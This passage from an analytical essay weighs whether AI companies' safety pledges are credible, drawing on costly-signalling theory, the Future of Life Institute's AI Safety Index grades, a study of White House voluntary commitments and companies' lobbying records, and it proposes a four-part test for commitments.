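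That theory explains Anthropic's behavior better than that of the companies that agreed with Anthropic. Musk and Hassabis were both behind, and a slowdown that preserved the ranking would have kept them behind. The theory also fits the events of September better than those of November, because delaying training alone shrinks Anthropic's lead instead of protecting it.

By then, Anthropic may also have wanted to repair its reputation among people worried about AI. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no incident had caused it, but he did not say whether the criticism had influenced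 it. If it did, Anthropic was responding to the same pressure from recruits and public opinion that it hopes will make its rivals more careful.

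## How can outsiders judge whether these statements mean anything?

Without knowing what an executive intends, outsiders can still work out what an insincere company would lose by making a statement, and compare the statement with what the company does. On the best available measures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose more about safety than their competitors, but all three have also weakened their promises to pause. So a company's frankness about danger or racing is weak evidence that it will hold back.

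### Four ways a promise can cost something

A developer that plans to rush has as much reason to sound careful as a careful one does, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart by what they say. Governments have the same problem when they judge each other's threats and promises. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the difficulty of being believed when everyone knows the speaker might gain by lying.

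Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The table adds an example from the AI companies for each kind.

| Kind of cost | How it works | CSET's example | An AI company's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The speaker promises in public and loses face by backing down | A public commitment to test models | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause |
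| Sunk cost | The speaker pays at the start | Building test facilities | OpenAI's release of performance figures that helped its rivals |
| Installment cost | The speaker pays in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems | Lasting access for outside evaluators |
| Reducible cost | The speaker pays at the start but may recover the money | Research into more interpretable models | Safety research that later makes a product more reliable |

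The cost of a promise makes it believable only if an insincere company would pay more to keep it than a sincere one. Suppose that each month of delay costs a developer $300 million, and that a reputation for caution brings in $500 million through recruits and customers. Two companies consider promising three months of safety tests before a launch. The careful one would have tested for two months anyway, so the promise costs it $300 million. The careless one would not have tested at all, so the promise costs it $900 million. Only the careful company gains by making the promise, so outsiders can believe a company that makes it.

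The promise could also include a competitor clause that lets a company stop testing when a rival launches. If the careless company expects to use the clause after one month, its cost falls to $300 million, and it will make the promise too. Outsiders can then no longer tell the two companies apart, although both still advertise three months of tests.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this property fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for instance, Z.ai and Mistral signed a commitment to publish a safety framework. Two years later neither had published one. Signing took almost no effort, so outsiders should have given the signatures little weight without a published framework.

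### The paper that angered Sam Altman

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The researchers thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had undercut this signal. They took Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a sign that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, and they classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

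CSET was right that holding back a product usually costs more than writing a document. But Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was hardly a signal in 2022, because few people outside the company knew about it. Anthropic explained the delay publicly in March 2023, when it was about to sell Claude and had reason to look responsible. Outsiders also had to take its word for why it had waited. The delay may have paid for itself later by attracting staff and customers who cared about safety, in which case CSET's "reducible" label would fit it better.

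Toner was a director of OpenAI when the paper came out in October 2023. Altman reprimanded her in an email, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker account based on a source familiar with the events. By that account, Altman tried to get Toner off the board, and other directors discovered that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not to manipulating anyone.

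Altman's complaint had some merit, since a regulator might give extra weight to criticism from a company's own director. The paper was also only part of a wider breakdown in trust between him and the board. Still, the episode shows the risk of relying on insiders to judge a company. Toner had an unusually good view of OpenAI because she sat on its board, and she lost her seat when Altman returned.

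Anthropic used both kinds of signal in April 2026. It published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as *The Deferral Trap* describes, and withheld the model from general release. This time the public could see the sacrifice as it happened, though Anthropic still gave selected partners access, so it kept some of the benefits. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about how leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models. As that practice spreads, outsiders will learn less from it about any one company's character, even if it makes the public safer.

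### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade companies' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey, which five returned.

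Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. The table compares those scores with the ones in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, and gives the summer grades in three domains.

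| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F | F |
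| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, which put it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The gaps between the top three companies and the rest are much larger. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers called even the better efforts in that domain "entirely inadequate".

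Three of the indicators bear directly on whether a company's mission can survive competition. For one of these, legal mandate, reviewers considered whether each company's structure would let it put safety before profit, especially under competitive pressure. They had evidence about Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation and xAI's decision to drop its benefit corporation status. The evidence sheet records little more about the other six companies than that they exist to make a profit. The reviewers graded Anthropic before its share sale changed how the founders and the trust divide control.

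Another indicator is how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders warn about catastrophe. The evidence sheet contrasts Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" with what he wrote in 2025, that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". It also contrasts Demis Hassabis, who wants the world to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

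The remaining indicator covers how companies respond to proposed safety laws, including their testimony and the coalitions they join. It is one of ten in the information-sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, lobbying would make up a tenth of that domain and a sixtieth of the overall score. It would count no more than whether a company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a chatbot. Reviewers can choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much lobbying counted.

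### Weaker pledges, higher grades

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if they approached their own red lines. Some had made their precautions depend on competitors. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

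This finding is among the Index's most reliable because anyone can compare the old and new policies. But the grades barely reflect it. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company dropped its implied promise to pause during that time. The grade probably rose because the indicators in this domain give credit for a detailed account of how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks, which Anthropic's new policy provides. A good grade therefore shows that a company has written a thorough framework, but not that it will keep to it when a rival gets ahead.

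The reviewers also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". They named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. They did not name Anthropic, but the evidence sheet describes a similar gap there. Dario Amodei's warnings grew sharper in early 2026, while the company weakened its unilateral commitments. Outsiders who rely only on leaders' statements, whether reassuring or alarming, could misjudge these companies.

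A company's practice can also differ from its written policies. The institute used 29 questions to score each company's whistleblower protection rules out of 10. Meta scored 4.7, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, but reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company and had suppressed dissent in other cases. This matters for every other measure here, because employees are often the only people who can say whether a published claim is true.

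### How far to trust the Index

The institute relies mainly on public evidence and admits that it cannot verify what companies say, so it must assume that their official reports are truthful. It often cannot tell whether a company has poor safeguards or keeps good ones secret. For example, it did not grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer.

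The review also had a June cut-off, so the reviewers could not consider the model that OpenAI shelved in September or the training run that Anthropic postponed in November. They complained that Anthropic had no independent audit, and they wrote before it let in embedded evaluators.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and its website now carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that sincerely believes such a ban would do harm would still lose marks for not endorsing the statement. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and so has its own position on the laws in question.

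These interests do not make the grades wrong. Experts, not the institute's staff, assign the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence so that readers can disagree. A reviewer who is harsh with every company will lower all the scores without necessarily changing their order. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute grades, and the evidence sheets are more useful than either.

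SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, publishes separate ratings of companies' safety frameworks, which it last updated in July 2026. It looks for systematic ways of finding risks, measurable thresholds that trigger a response, adequate safeguards, and clear responsibility for decisions. This is a good way to find gaps in a document, such as a threshold with no number attached, but it cannot show whether anyone follows the document. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers assigned the grades. If both organisations criticise the same framework, those are not two independent findings.

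### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

A better test is to take an old promise and look for evidence that the company kept it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and report on their systems' limits.

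The researchers broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. A company received a point only if its own published material, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53. No company had a perfect score, even though none of the promises required a company to slow down.

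Companies scored best where disclosure helped them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. But 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score for that commitment was 17 per cent. (The paper's text also gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it describes are too low to produce that average.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

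A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without publishing proof, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A point can be equally misleading. Several companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they did not make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for good steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps.

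It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing showed what those companies were already doing but did not restrain them. To tell whether a promise restrains a company, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned to do beforehand. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet it.

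### What companies say and what they lobby for

Lobbying is often more revealing than a speech because a company spends money and political goodwill to get a particular result. The table lists statements about danger alongside policy conduct. Most of the table's content comes from the Index's evidence and its reviewers' judgments.

| Company | On the danger | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 per cent | Generally supportive, including of California's SB 53 |
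| OpenAI | The risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic" | Opposed SB 53; changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis compares the risks to climate change | "Largely uncooperative on policy" |
| Meta | More attention to catastrophic risks since its 2025 change of leadership | Adversarial; declined to sign the EU's code of practice |
| xAI | Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" | Mostly silent, though Musk personally backed an earlier Californian bill |
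| Mistral | Plays the danger down | Signed the EU's code of practice |

Mistral's row shows that a company can dismiss the danger and still accept rules, in this case a voluntary code that helps it comply with a European law it must obey anyway. Hassabis may be sincere, but he does not decide what Google tells legislators, so his sincerity is poor evidence of the company's intentions.

A company's warnings may be true even if it opposes a safety bill, since the bill might be badly written or the company might prefer one national law to many state laws. Outsiders can test these explanations by asking which version of the bill the company would accept. A company that wants a better law should be able to name the clauses it would keep. If the company objects to every version, or supports only a federal law that has no chance of passing, it probably does not want a law.

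Support for mandatory audits is a particularly good test of whether a company means what it says. Illinois's SB 315 includes a requirement for independent audits, and the Index's reviewers found that none of the leading companies yet had a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. A company that supports such a requirement is asking for an obligation it does not already meet, which is better evidence of sincerity than support for a rule it already follows.

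Political donations also show what people want from a law, though not always what their company wants. The Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and opposes a patchwork of state AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its first backers. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both donations were large enough to make the donors' positions hard to deny, but Anthropic's is better evidence of corporate policy because the money came from the company, whereas Brockman gave his own.

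Warnings about open-weight models are harder to interpret. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that sells access to closed models may sincerely fear this and still profit from rules against open ones. Anthropic, for example, warned the White House in 2025 about DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. Later that year, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its standing in AI on open models. The hackers had used a closed model, so the incident was more embarrassing for Anthropic than for its open competitors.

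Outsiders can ask whether a proposed rule would bind the company proposing it. A duty to test every powerful model for help with biological weapons would apply to Claude as much as to R1. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release would not burden Anthropic, but it would rule out open-weight releases. The second rule might still be justified, but legislators should want evidence for it from someone who does not sell closed models.

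### A four-part test

Outsiders can ask four questions about any statement. Is it specific enough that people could agree on whether the company had kept it? Would it burden an insincere company more than a sincere one? Can someone outside the company check it? And would it be hard for the company to reverse when circumstances change? The table applies these questions to three commitments.

| Commitment | Specific? | Costly? | Checkable? | Hard to reverse? |
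|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause (2018) | Partly: it suggests a two-year trigger but does not define a suitable rival | Cheap to make in 2018; enormously expensive to keep now | No: OpenAI judges its rivals and the timing | Partly: agreements with two states refer to the Charter, but nothing clearly fixes its text |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Mostly: no more powerful models without the required safeguards | Yes, if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready | Partly: the policy was public, but Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests | No: Anthropic replaced it in 2026 |
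| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Partly: named organisations have access, but the companies set its scope | Moderately: evaluators may publish embarrassing findings, but cannot stop a release | Mostly: evaluators can report publicly, subject to redactions | Partly: a company can end the access, but people would notice |

None of the three meets every criterion. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly specific and could have required a very large sacrifice, but the company was free to withdraw it and did so when the sacrifice looked too great. The stop-and-assist clause would require an even larger sacrifice, but a company that decides for itself whether the clause applies may never have to make it.

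The evaluator commitment is the easiest of the three to check, and the only one the companies have clearly begun to carry out. It also demands the least, because a company can carry on whatever the evaluators report. The four questions help outsiders judge whether a promise is believable, but not whether it is enough. A company could make a credible promise to publish weekly safety reports and still build something catastrophic.

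A commitment that is hard to reverse should still be possible to change. Anthropic found after two years that some of its thresholds did not work, and a company that could never correct such mistakes would be unwise to make commitments. A better arrangement would make changes slow and public. For example, a company could be required to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, or to get the consent of someone with no financial stake. OpenAI must already notify California of changes to its mission and could accept a similar duty for its safety framework. A longer notice period would give critics time to respond before a company weakened a safeguard in a competitive emergency.

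### Candour and restraint need separate scores

A company is candid when it admits that it competes, that its precautions depend on rivals and that it makes those rivals hurry. It shows restraint when it does less than it otherwise would have, or acts later. A company can show both or only one. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but the Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. Anthropic, by contrast, held back Claude in 2022 without telling the public.

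Grading candour and restraint together hides differences between companies. Suppose one company scores 9 out of 10 for candour and 3 for restraint, and another scores 3 and 9. Both average 6, but they call for different responses. Legislators can believe the first company when it says that competition is pushing it to take risks, and should consider rules that bind the whole industry. They should ask the second to publish more, so that others can check its precautions and copy them.

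A single grade also gives companies bad incentives. If graders treat an honest competitor clause as a safety failure, a company will do better to delete the clause and quietly lower its safeguards when a rival gets ahead. If they count honesty as safety, a company can improve its grade by publishing an alarming essay while training its next model on schedule. Separate scores for honesty and safety would give Anthropic and OpenAI credit for publishing the conditions on their promises, without treating those conditions as precautions.

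Restraint is harder to judge than candour, which leaves a public record, because it depends on what a company would otherwise have done. A cancelled training run may leave no public record, and a company can announce a "delay" to a model that would not have been ready on time anyway. Evaluators with continuing access could record planned training and release dates in advance, compare them with what happened, and publish the differences once doing so would no longer give rivals an advantage.
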